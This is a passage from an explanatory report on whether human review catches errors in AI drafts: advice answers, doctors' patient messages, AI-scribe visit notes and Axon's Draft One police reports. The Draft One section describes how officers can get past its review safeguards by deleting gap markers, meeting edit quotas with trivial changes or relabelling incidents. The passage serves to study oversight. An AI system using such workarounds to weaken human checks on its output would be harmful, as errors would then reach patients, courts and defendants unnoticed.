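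The expansion came later than planned. *Building better frontline services* reports that by the summer of 2026, Caddy supported over 40 local offices, with more than 70 on a waiting list and a goal of reaching all 250. Its 90% approval rating from advisers shouldn't be read as an improvement on the trial's 80%, because the trial figure reflected supervisors' decisions about individual answers. Advisers may be rating how useful they find the tool, and they often can't tell whether an answer is right.

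The same page says Caddy sends responses for human checks "when needed". In 2025, Citizens Advice required a supervisor to review every response. The new wording may be imprecise, or offices may now let some answers through without a supervisor. i.AI does not say which. If the rule has changed, the workflow in those offices differs from the one in the trial, where a supervisor approved every answer.

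## Doctors signing off AI-drafted messages and visit notes

A doctor who approves an AI draft is usually better placed to catch mistakes than Caddy's supervisors, who approve answers for clients they never meet. The doctor can open the patient's record, may have treated the patient for years and is responsible for what she signs. If expert approval can make up for a model's mistakes in any field, it should do so in medicine.

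Doctors now review AI-drafted replies to messages that patients send through a portal, the secure website or app where patients see their records and contact their clinic. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that over 100 health systems already use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes. Doctors also review visit notes that a program drafts from a recording of the consultation.

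### Four planted errors

In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues simulated message sign-off. According to Medical Economics, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, editing each as they saw fit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained serious errors. For example, one misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

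The fourth draft answered a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a condition in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. The condition can kill within days and needs hospital treatment, but the vomiting it causes can look like a stomach bug. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Every sentence might have been true of another child, but the draft was dangerous because it didn't say to seek urgent care. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

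They did little better on the other three. According to a synopsis by the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal properly with each error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. In the earlier formula, that makes the combined detection and repair rate about a third. Review would have cut the share of faulty messages from 22% to about 15%, assuming nobody spoiled a good draft.

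Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in place. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful reading would have misjudged these physicians.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians called the drafts safe to use and 90% said they trusted them. At least 14 of the 20 therefore let an error through and still called the drafts safe.

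Twenty people are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. If 15 out of 20 miss an error, the true miss rate among similar doctors could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. The study therefore can't show that the child's emergency was harder to spot than the misspelt medicine, and four errors are too few to establish which kinds doctors tend to miss. The results still make a high detection rate very unlikely. If similar doctors caught 80% of errors like these, the chance that 13 or more out of 20 would miss a particular one would be less than one in 10,000.

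Doctors in a real clinic could miss more or fewer errors than those in the simulation. A doctor who knows the child might remember that diabetes runs in the family. But more than one in five of the simulation's drafts were faulty, and people generally miss more errors when errors are rarer. Biro and colleagues suggest that the run of good drafts made the physicians less vigilant.

### How a draft steers the reply

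A draft can change what a doctor tells a patient even if she catches its mistakes. In 2023, six cancer specialists at a Boston hospital answered invented patient messages, first on their own and later by editing replies from GPT-4. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) report in *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* that the specialists considered the drafts fit to send unedited 58% of the time, but judged that 7.7% could lead to severe harm or death if sent that way.

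The journal version, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), splits the 7.7% into 11 ratings of severe harm and one of death, out of 156. Two specialists rated some of the drafts, so the percentage is a share of ratings rather than of drafts. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was or what the patient should do. Errors in the model's medical knowledge were less often the problem.

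The specialists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. The edited replies also stayed close to the drafts in content. They contained more education and self-care advice than the specialists' own replies, and were less likely to promise a direct action, such as a prescription or a test. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Chen and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft to express their own.

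Anchoring also made the specialists agree with each other more. Agreement between the content of two specialists' replies to the same patient was 0.10 when they wrote without a draft and 0.52 when they edited one, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A hospital might welcome the consistency, but two specialists who edit the same draft can both leave in the same mistakes.

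The drafts' influence was mixed. A busy specialist's 34-word reply may leave out things a patient would like to know, and the specialists kept much of the drafts' extra information because they thought it was good. They also edited harmful drafts more heavily than harmless ones, so they noticed at least some of the danger. The study was small and used an old model. The specialists also did not know that an AI had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they guessed that a person had. This may have made them more trusting than a doctor who sees an "AI draft" label.

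### What a 26% reduction in editing means

Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire studied what doctors would have to change in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to the college's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves, but adapting the AI to physicians can reduce editing by 26%.

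Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, started with 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural health system. They used about 144,000 of these for training and tested the models on three sets totalling 700 messages. For each message, they compared the AI's draft with a reply written by a clinician. A small language model trained for the task searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. They counted unmatched content in the reply as text the clinician would have to add, and unmatched content in the draft as text to delete.

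If m sentences match, x need deleting and y need adding, the draft's score is:

edit score = 2m / (2m + x + y)

The best commercial model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, with instructions that described the kinds of content clinicians include. Clinicians could keep about 20% of its draft, and the draft covered about 43% of what they wanted to send. At roughly those rates, a clinician who wants to send ten sentences would get a draft of 20, with four she could use.

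| Way of producing the reply | Sentences deleted | Sentences written | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write on a blank page | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Edit the draft | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Delete the whole draft, then write | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The edit score here is 8/30, or 27%, close to the 26% that the paper reports. The denominator is the length of the draft plus the length of the final reply, so the score measures the saving compared with deleting the whole draft sentence by sentence and then writing a new reply, which few doctors would do. Editing the draft takes more than twice as many changes as starting from a blank page.

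In this example, editing saves her time only if she can read and discard a sentence in less than a quarter of the time she needs to write one. She may well manage that with an obviously useless paragraph, but probably not with a plausible medical claim that she has to check first. Nobody timed the clinicians, though Dartmouth says future work will. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that the benefit will be substantial only once doctors need to change less than 30% of a draft.

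A draft can score low without being wrong. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24, slightly below the best model. Clinicians ask different questions and disagree about how much to warn patients, so no single draft will suit them all. The 26% also comes from one of the easier tests, which used 100 partly synthetic messages and replies from clinicians asked to write an ideal answer. On replies that clinicians had actually sent, the average scores were no higher than 0.15, though the team tested only small models on those for privacy reasons.

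The drafts' most worrying fault was that they seldom included questions for the patient. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote in about constant nausea. The AI drafted a suggestion that she might need to adjust her diet while getting used to the drug. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

Across the test sets, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but the small models did so in only 2% of their drafts when given no special instructions. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Telling the models what clinicians' replies usually contain raised the share with symptom questions to 26%, but they gave assessments just as often. Further training on examples brought both figures near the clinicians' level. A builder who can change only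 the instructions may therefore get a model to ask more questions but not to give fewer assessments.

Anchoring makes it harder for a doctor to notice that a draft is missing a question. If the draft says that nausea can settle with a change of diet, she already has a reasonable answer. To improve on it, she has to set it aside and think about the patient from the beginning, which is the work the draft was supposed to spare her.

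### Drafts in daily use

Doctors often ignore the drafts. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* reports that in an eight-month trial of GPT-4 inside a medical records system, 27 clinicians used 17.5% of the 7,605 replies the model drafted. Rewriting the model's instructions reduced the clinicians' negative comments, but they used the drafts less often. After nurses joined the trial, the share of drafts used rose to 35.8%.

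*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found low use in live pilots, and clinicians nearly always edited the drafts they did use. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes one of the clearer gains, from research at New York University, where drafts saved only about 20 seconds per reply. Reviewing and editing the drafts might cancel out that saving.

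Low use of the drafts offers some protection, because a doctor who can discard a draft with one click will probably discard the long or clumsy ones. Fewer bad drafts therefore probably reach patients than the simulation suggests. But a doctor will only discard a draft that looks bad to her, and most physicians let through the reply about the stomach virus, which was fluent and reassuring.

### From recording to signed note

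A visit note records what the patient said, what the doctor found and what the two agreed to do. Other doctors rely on it later, often without meeting the one who signed it. An AI scribe drafts the note so that the doctor can look at the patient instead of the keyboard. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking heart clinic, reports that eye contact improved immediately and documentation time per visit fell by about 30%.

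The scribe records the consultation, and speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript with a timestamp for each word. A language model then writes the note from the transcript. As in the legal research tools, either the model or a separate program can link each sentence of the note to the relevant lines of the transcript. Clicking a sentence can then open those lines and, using the timestamps, play that part of the recording.

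Such links work well against invented statements. *One note in three* (2026), which checks notes from three scribes in use against the transcripts, describes a doctor who arranged an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's activity, if reception could find a free slot. The note recorded the ECG as done. A doctor who clicked on that sentence would hear herself making the arrangement. In another case, the doctor asked whether a previous clinician had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note stated that she had explained them herself. The link would probably lead to a passage about aspirin, so she would have to look beyond the topic and notice that the passage contains a question and no explanation.

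Doctors can also catch transcription errors by listening to the recording. At the heart clinic, the software transcribed the stomach medicine pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and turned the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. If a link opens only the transcript, the doctor will find the same wrong words there, and the note will seem to match its source. A doctor would recognise "plant care" as a mistake, but could easily miss "fifteen" in place of "fifty" without hearing the recording.

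### Why links do not reveal omissions

*One note in three* also describes a consultation in which the clinician asked about allergies, the patient answered, and the clinician prescribed a drug, but the note doesn't mention allergies. A doctor could check every sentence in the note against its linked passage and never hear the patient's answer, because the links start from sentences in the note and none leads to that part of the recording. The same problem arises in another consultation, where the clinician told the patient that he probably had gastroenteritis but the note gave no diagnosis.

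*For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes, also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot. The doctor has an advantage over the housing officer or Caddy's supervisor because she was in the room. But she has to remember the conversation, perhaps after seeing a dozen other patients, while reading a tidy account that may well shape what she remembers.

A program can find some omissions by working in the opposite direction, from the recording to the note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes a method that maps the medical concepts in the transcript and the relations between them. The method compares this map with the draft, lists what the draft lacks and tells the model to add it. It changes neither the model nor the instructions for the first draft, so builders could use it with a model they cannot alter.

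Much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note. A program that adds every missing concept will make the note longer and may include things the doctor would have left out, which gives her more to check. A builder could instead show her the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the note draws on and let her decide what to add. That would take more of her time, though less than listening to the whole recording. Predictable omissions are easier to catch. For example, a simple program can prevent the doctor from closing a note that contains a prescription but doesn't mention allergies. It would still miss a symptom that nobody thought to put on its list of required items.

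None of these checks can recover information that nobody said aloud. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on AI scribes, points out that the scribes miss body language and visible signs of distress. If a doctor sees a patient wince as he sits down and neither of them mentions it, she has to add it to the note herself.

### How often the notes are wrong

The University of California, Davis tested an AI scribe with 31 volunteer physicians in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scribe drafted 7,545 notes and the physicians assessed 356 of them for errors. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

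| Type of error | Notes affected | Notes with an error rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common problem, but inventions were more often serious. About 22% of the notes with an invention had one rated 4 or 5, compared with 11% of the notes with an omission. The serious inventions and mix-ups included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain and a statement that a patient had diabetes. The serious omissions included a CT scan that the doctor had discussed and a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

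Of the 356 notes, 19 (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. If the rest had such errors at the same rate, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with them in two months. The study doesn't show how many of those errors remained in the signed notes.

The physicians could report only the errors they noticed. They assessed the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit and did not compare them with a transcript. For omissions, the survey asked whether the draft left out anything they would have put in the note. The true share could be higher than 18%, because a physician who had forgotten a remark would answer no, or lower, because one who likes detailed notes might report a harmless gap.

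Other studies also found that omissions are common, though their measures differ. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, which also relied on clinicians auditing their own notes, reports that omissions are the most frequent error in research of this kind. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found missing words or information in the output of all six. Estimates of invented information vary more. *Beyond human ears* cites rates of around 1% to 3%, well below the 11.5% at Davis, and explains that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others use a broader definition.

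### What doctors' edits reveal

The scribe's supplier also measured how much the Davis physicians edited the notes. Across the 960 notes with usable data, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Some physicians changed about 2% of the words on average, and one changed 69%.

These figures are easy to collect, but they are a poor measure of errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors in the 26 notes they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes for which the supplier had data, presumably to improve the style or add details that their specialty needs. Conversely, adding "allergic to penicillin" to a 300-word note changes only 1% of it but could save the patient's life. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the share of notes that nobody edits, which seems a better use of the data. As with Caddy's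 approval rate, a rise could reflect better drafts or less careful reading, so the clinic would then have to check a sample of notes.

Some evidence suggests that review can work well. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The physicians reviewing drafted messages did far worse. This may be because a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly. *For the record* also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, and few studies measure this time.

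### Whether doctors follow the links

Links to source documents help only if doctors open them. The closest evidence on whether they do comes from tools that summarise a patient's existing records. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians opened 252 such links during 87 reviews of complex cases, an average of 2.9 per review. Averages for individual cases ranged from 0.9 to 5.8.

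*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* tested a design closer to the one described above, in which each sentence of an AI summary links to its source. Clinicians rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average and said it made checking easier. They opened the source when they felt a statement needed checking. The study did not measure how many errors they found with the design.

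Selective checking is sensible, because opening every link could take a doctor as long as writing the note herself. But she will mostly check statements that already look doubtful or important. She would probably check an unexpected diagnosis of diabetes, but has less reason to check a sentence saying that she explained the risks of aspirin, because she often explains them. Neither study covered visit notes, which doctors may feel even less need to check because they have just heard the conversation.

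### What is lost when the recording is deleted

Clinics have good reasons not to keep recordings indefinitely. People say things in a consultation that don't belong in anyone's file, and they may speak less freely if they know the clinic will store every word. At Davis, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Correcting the note removes the mistake, but a stored recording would still contain the spouse's private information.

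Once the clinic deletes the recording, the links stop working or, at best, lead to a transcript that may contain the same mishearing. A patient who remembers mentioning his weight loss can no longer prove it, and neither can a doctor who did explain the risks of a drug. If the clinic has kept the first draft, it can still see what the doctor changed, but it can't tell whether the remaining errors came from the speech recognition, the language model or the doctor's own edits. It also can't count past omissions after learning that a model update made them more common.

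Errors in a signed note can also spread. Suppose a doctor signs a note without noticing the false statement that her patient has diabetes. A year later, another AI tool summarises his records for a surgeon and links "diabetes" to the signed note. The summary matches the note, so the surgeon has no obvious reason to doubt it. Only the original recording of the visit could have shown that nobody said he had diabetes.

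A clinic could keep each recording for a few weeks after the doctor signs, so that patients have time to read the note and object. It could also ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings longer and have someone compare them with the signed notes. Keeping only the extracts that the note links to would store much less private conversation. A reviewer could still use the extracts to catch statements the scribe invented, but not to find omissions, because whatever the scribe left out is in the parts that no sentence links to.

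## Draft One and forced review of police reports

Police departments normally keep recordings that a clinic would delete, at least for a period set by their own rules. An officer who doubts a sentence in her AI-drafted report can therefore replay the recording. Checking matters because prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges and judges use them to decide on bail.

Draft One writes police reports from the audio recorded by an officer's body camera. Its maker, Axon, is the world's largest producer of these cameras and also makes the Taser. The tools in law and medicine mostly relied on professionals to read drafts carefully, but Axon added steps to its software that force officers to do something to a draft before they can use it.

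### From the camera to the signature

Suppose two neighbours quarrel over a parking space, and one accuses the other of pushing her. A witness tells the officer, "He didn't push her," but because of noise from a passing lorry, the software transcribes this as "He did push her." The officer arrests nobody but sends the police report to a prosecutor.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process as of May. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, she can request a draft. She selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words.

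The software then suggests details she might add. Axon's *AI Era Plan Q4 2025 Update* (2025) lists examples such as the location, the reason for a stop and what the officer saw. She can type or speak her answers, or skip this step. If her department allows it, she can also create a draft from her own account, without a recording.

A language model turns all this into a narrative, normally in the first person. In 2024 the model came from OpenAI, and Axon wrote the instructions for it. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) notes that police cannot inspect the algorithms that organise the draft, so a department has to rely on both companies to trace the source of an error.

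The officer can discard the draft or insert it into an editing window, where she revises it. She then types her name under a statement that she takes responsibility for the text. Depending on the department's software, she copies the narrative into a separate records system or submits the report to a supervisor.

The model uses only the audio, not the video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage who pointed out that a draft will lack anything an officer saw but didn't mention. In KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write*, California prosecutor Rebecca Baum gives injuries, signs of intoxication and a witness's demeanour as examples of such details. She worries most that drafts will omit details suggesting a person is innocent, which prosecutors must disclose.

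Axon advises officers to describe what they see aloud. Wendy Venegas, an officer in East Palo Alto, told KQED that she now makes remarks such as "the bloody knife, is on the floor." These remarks fill gaps in the draft but also put the officer's interpretation into the source transcript. KQED mentions research by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on officers who shouted "stop resisting" at people who were complying. A draft that reports resistance would match such a transcript even though the people were complying. An Axon designer called the concern real but did not think Draft One would make it worse.

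Language causes other mistakes. After Venegas interviewed a 14-year-old girl in Spanish about a fight between the girl's father and boyfriend, the draft confused who was speaking and who was related to whom. Venegas called such mistakes easy to correct, and they are for an officer who has just left the scene, but in a domestic case they could swap the accuser and the accused. Axon announced English drafts from Spanish audio in its *AI Era Plan Newsletter Q2 2025* (2025), but the 2026 guide still lists English as the only supported language, with instructions for officers to translate aloud.

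### What each safeguard proves

| Safeguard | Can the department turn it off? | What gets an officer past it |
|---|---|---|
| [INSERT] gaps | The guide describes no such setting | Filling or deleting every gap |
| Planted absurd errors | Yes | Deleting each one |
| Minimum share of changed words | Yes, or reduce it to a warning | Changing, moving or deleting 10% to 40% of the words |
| Blocked incident types | Yes | Entering details that the department allows |
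| Transcript beside the draft | The guide describes no such setting | Nothing, since she need not read it |
| Signed acknowledgement | No, but it can change the wording | Typing her name |

**[INSERT] gaps.** Where the recording lacks something a report usually needs, the model inserts a note in brackets. A short sample draft in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* has seven such notes, including one for how the officer measured a driver's speed. The software does not accept a report that still contains a note. This is one of the few measures in any of these workflows that points a reviewer to an omission. But it works only for omissions the model detects, and the officer can get past the check by deleting the note without adding the missing information. In the neighbours' case, the transcript seems clear about the push, so nothing there would prompt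 the model to insert a note.

A department can have Draft One plant absurd sentences in the draft, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels". They appear only after the officer inserts the draft, and she cannot copy or submit the text until she has removed them. Removing them shows that she has at least skimmed the draft, but not that she has compared it with the recording, because the sentences are obviously false. She could still miss a plausible error such as "He pushed her", which looks like an ordinary sentence in a police report.

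Slipping faulty drafts into a housing officer's queue, as suggested earlier, would measure how often she catches errors. Absurd errors can't measure this because they are far easier to spot than real ones. Axon could instead plant believable errors, such as changing "left hand" to "right hand", and record how many officers corrected them before trying to submit. The software would have a record of the words it had changed and could hold back any report that still contained them. However, this safeguard could fail. According to EFF, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around the existing safeguards at least three times. If a planted error reached a court file, a believable one could mislead a jury, which is a more serious harm than the embarrassment a stray squirrel would cause the department.

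**Minimum changes.** A department can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Removing planted errors doesn't count towards the total, but deleting or moving other words does. With a 400-word draft and a 10% threshold, the officer could apparently pass by moving one 40-word paragraph or by filling five gaps with eight words each. Filling the gaps would be useful, but it would leave every sentence the model wrote unchanged, including the one about the push.

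Even without a quota, edits are poor evidence of checking, as shown by the physicians who edited faulty drafts but left the errors in. A 40% quota would also force an officer with an accurate 400-word draft to change 160 words, and each needless change could introduce a mistake.

Departments can block drafts for whole categories of incident, such as sexual offences or impaired driving. The default settings also block drafts for felonies (the more serious crimes) and any incident with an arrest. These blocks limit the harm an error can do, but they don't help anyone find errors. The officer enters the incident details herself, so she could relabel an incident to get a draft. To catch this, someone would have to check the log, which would show the blocked request and the new label.

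Reports on minor incidents may get the least scrutiny, so using Draft One for them first may be less cautious than it sounds. More than 95% of American criminal cases end in plea bargains and minor offences dominate the courts, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. A defendant may accept a small penalty before any lawyer plays the body-camera recording.

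An officer can read the transcript beside her draft, which should help her catch anything the model invented. But only the audio would reveal the mistake about the push, as with the medicines that the clinic's software misheard. According to the guide, officers in a new user role can by default read transcripts and use Draft One, but cannot play the recordings until an administrator changes the permission. This seems the hardest default setting to defend, since it removes the most reliable check while leaving the drafting tool switched on.

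Before using the narrative, the officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed it in detail, made any necessary edits and is willing to testify to its accuracy. This establishes who is responsible for the report. The prospect of defending it in court may make some officers read more carefully, but a signature is not evidence that they did. Axon (2025) reported in its April release notes that it had loosened the requirement after feedback that it was too restrictive. Officers can now copy up to half the draft into another records system, 250 characters at a time, before signing.

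### Checking a draft against memory

In the standard acknowledgement, the officer confirms that the report matches her "recollection of the reported events". Her memory is a useful check, especially for things the camera missed, but reading a false draft can change what she remembers.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of it, which was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. Those who had read false details remembered the incident less accurately and perceived it differently, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

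An officer who reads "he pushed her" may therefore start to remember a push, or at least a witness describing one. She could then sign the acknowledgement honestly and repeat the error confidently in court. Her testimony would seem to confirm the report, although her memory came from the report.

Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards, having some participants look for errors in the report and others watch body-camera footage. Both largely removed the harm. Participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there probably remembers it better, though she may also have attended several other calls that day. People in an experiment may also look for errors more diligently than an officer writing her fourth report of a shift. Still, the result is encouraging for departments that let officers watch the footage, and it is a reason to change the default for new roles.

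### What supervisors notice

After the officer signs, a supervisor usually reviews the report. This second check could catch what the officer missed, but the supervisor was not at the scene and normally has only the text unless she opens the recording.

Axon's quality study had the same limitation. The company gave 24 outside experts in policing, criminal law and inclusion 59 narratives that officers had written alone and 59 that officers had edited from Draft One drafts. The experts didn't know which were which, and two of them scored each narrative from 1 to 5 on each measure.

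| Measure | Officer alone | Draft One, edited by officer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were larger than chance would easily explain. Axon attributes the results partly to careful calibration, which it says keeps the narratives factual. The study cannot support that claim, because none of the five measures compares a narrative with its recording. A well-written account of a push that never happened would score highly on all of them. Even "completeness" measures only whether a narrative seems to cover what matters, and a reader who doesn't know about a witness would not notice that the narrative left her out. Axon also chose the narratives from agencies that share data with it, rather than randomly assigning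 officers to use the tool, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and former police officer, did ask about accuracy in a later experiment. His team recruited 92 senior officers, who had approved reports for an average of almost 22 years, and collected 354 ratings of 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial. According to the ACLU, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80 reports.

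The senior officers could not tell which reports involved AI. Overall quality did not differ reliably, but the officers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. These reports were also harder to read, with longer words and a higher school-grade level. Axon's experts had preferred the language of Draft One reports, so the same polish may seem professional to some readers and heavy to others.

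The accuracy result is only suggestive. Its p-value was 0.038, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the tool made no difference. But the team tested six qualities, and with six independent tests, at least one would show such a gap about a fifth of the time. All six estimates went against AI, which strengthens the result somewhat, though less than it seems, because someone who dislikes a report will tend to rate it lower on everything. The ratings also measure perceived accuracy, so they can reflect contradictions within a report but not errors a reader has no way to notice, such as writing "did" when a witness said "didn't".

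Senior officers approved about 22% of reports in each group. They were strict with both groups, but no stricter with the AI-assisted reports, even though they rated those as less accurate and less complete. The ACLU finds the ratings reassuring and concludes that AI writing does not fool experienced police managers. The equal approval rates are less reassuring, because noticing that a report is weaker doesn't protect anyone if the supervisor approves it anyway. Adams and his colleagues suggest training on what quality means, and safeguards that don't depend on supervisors recognising AI text.

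### Whether it saves time

Departments buy Draft One mainly to free officers from paperwork. Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said colleagues spent 82% less time on reports. KQED reports that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, measured an average of eight minutes per report with the tool and 23 without it. But officers may well have picked the easier incidents for it, since one of Axon's training videos is called "Start with Simple Calls".

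Adams, Barter and colleagues avoided this problem in *No Man's Hand* (2024) by assigning officers at random. In Manchester, New Hampshire, 42 patrol officers used Draft One and 43 wrote reports as usual. The researchers used the department's records system to measure the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

Reports took 30 minutes less on average in the Draft One group, but a few reports stayed open for so long that this difference could easily be due to chance. When the longest 5% were excluded, officers with Draft One took about three minutes more, on reports that averaged 47 minutes. The margin of error for that result ranges from four minutes saved to ten minutes lost. A comparison using a year of data and 6,084 reports also found no significant effect.

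The trial therefore makes a large time saving very unlikely for ordinary reports in Manchester, but a small one remains possible. Adams and colleagues suggest that many officers already used templates, and that much of the time goes on entering every person and item of property into forms, which Draft One did not do. They timed the whole report rather than just the narrative, so a saving of five minutes on the narrative could be hard to detect. The trial also covered only one department and an early version of the product. According to EFF, Anchorage police reached a similar conclusion from their own experience.

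Officers' impressions of the tool were more favorable. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the Manchester officers afterwards and found that 48% of those who had used Draft One reported saving time. Supervisors also thought the reports had improved. Editing a draft may feel quicker than starting from a blank page, and Venegas told KQED that it helps with writer's block. That benefits tired officers but does not put more police on patrol.

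Every safeguard also takes some of the time the tool might save. An officer who replays a 20-minute recording to check a 400-word draft has probably lost more time than she gained. A department that turns on all the optional checks may be paying for little more than better grammar. In East Palo Alto, the price in 2024 was about $70 per camera per month.

### The missing first draft

A department needs to compare the model's draft with the signed report to know whether its officers catch the model's errors. In July 2025, EFF reported that this was usually impossible because Draft One did not keep its drafts. Once an officer had copied the text into another records system and closed the browser tab, the original draft was lost.

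Axon designed Draft One this way deliberately. In a discussion aimed at police, a product manager said the company did not want "to create more disclosure headaches for our customers" and prosecutors, and that nobody needed to worry about extra copies. Another Axon representative compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report.

EFF rightly rejects the comparison, since a word processor doesn't write the first version. An officer who types that a man made a threatening gesture is making a claim about what she saw, but a model that writes it has inferred it from sound. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" to show that he is listening. The model could turn that into agreement, or even a confession, and without the draft nobody could tell whether the error came from the model or the officer. Disclosing drafts may cause "disclosure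 headaches", but it would also give the defence lawyer a chance to find out.

The video can show that a report is wrong, but not how it became wrong. Ian White, a police captain in Campbell, California, told KQED that the video is the "gold standard" for resolving mistakes in a report. He would be right in the neighbours' case, because anyone who plays the recording will hear "didn't". But a prosecutor would also want to know whether the officer had lied or had overlooked the software's mistake, and the department would want to know how many other reports contain the same kind of mistake. EFF's Matthew Guariglia worries that an officer caught in a lie could blame the AI.

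Draft One's limited logs showed when an officer requested a draft and when she signed, but EFF found no way to list every report that involved the tool. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not produce such a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 reports, but only because each contained a searchable disclosure. Axon was tracking this information internally and eventually exported the data for the police in Frederick. EFF asked Axon for clarification but had not received an answer by publication. By May 2026, Axon's guide included a usage report covering all of a department's officers.

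### What California requires, and whether the product complies

California's public defenders sponsored a bill, SB 524, to close the gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) explains legislators' concern with a medical example in which an AI scribe recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after he mentioned pine needles in his yard. Associations of police chiefs and officers opposed the bill. The governor signed it in October 2025, and it is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code.

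| The law requires | What Draft One offers | What the agency still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A prominent notice that names the AI program and includes a set sentence on its use | A custom header or footer | Write the notice and check that officers don't delete it |
| The officer's signature that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | A typed name under a statement the agency can edit | Replace the standard wording, which refers to her recollection, or get the signature elsewhere |
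| The first AI draft, for as long as the agency keeps the report | A retention setting | Turn it on and prevent early deletion |
| An audit trail showing who used the AI and what footage it drew on | A log with the user's name and the recordings | Keep the log as long as the report |

When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that departments would need to get Axon to change its product, find their own way to save drafts, or use a different product. Axon's guide gives December 2025 as the release date for a retention feature. The May 2026 edition still describes the release in the future tense, but it also lists a report for downloading original drafts among the tools available to administrators, so the feature has probably been released. If so, an agency can comply with the law while using Draft One, but only if it turns on retention, which is off by default.

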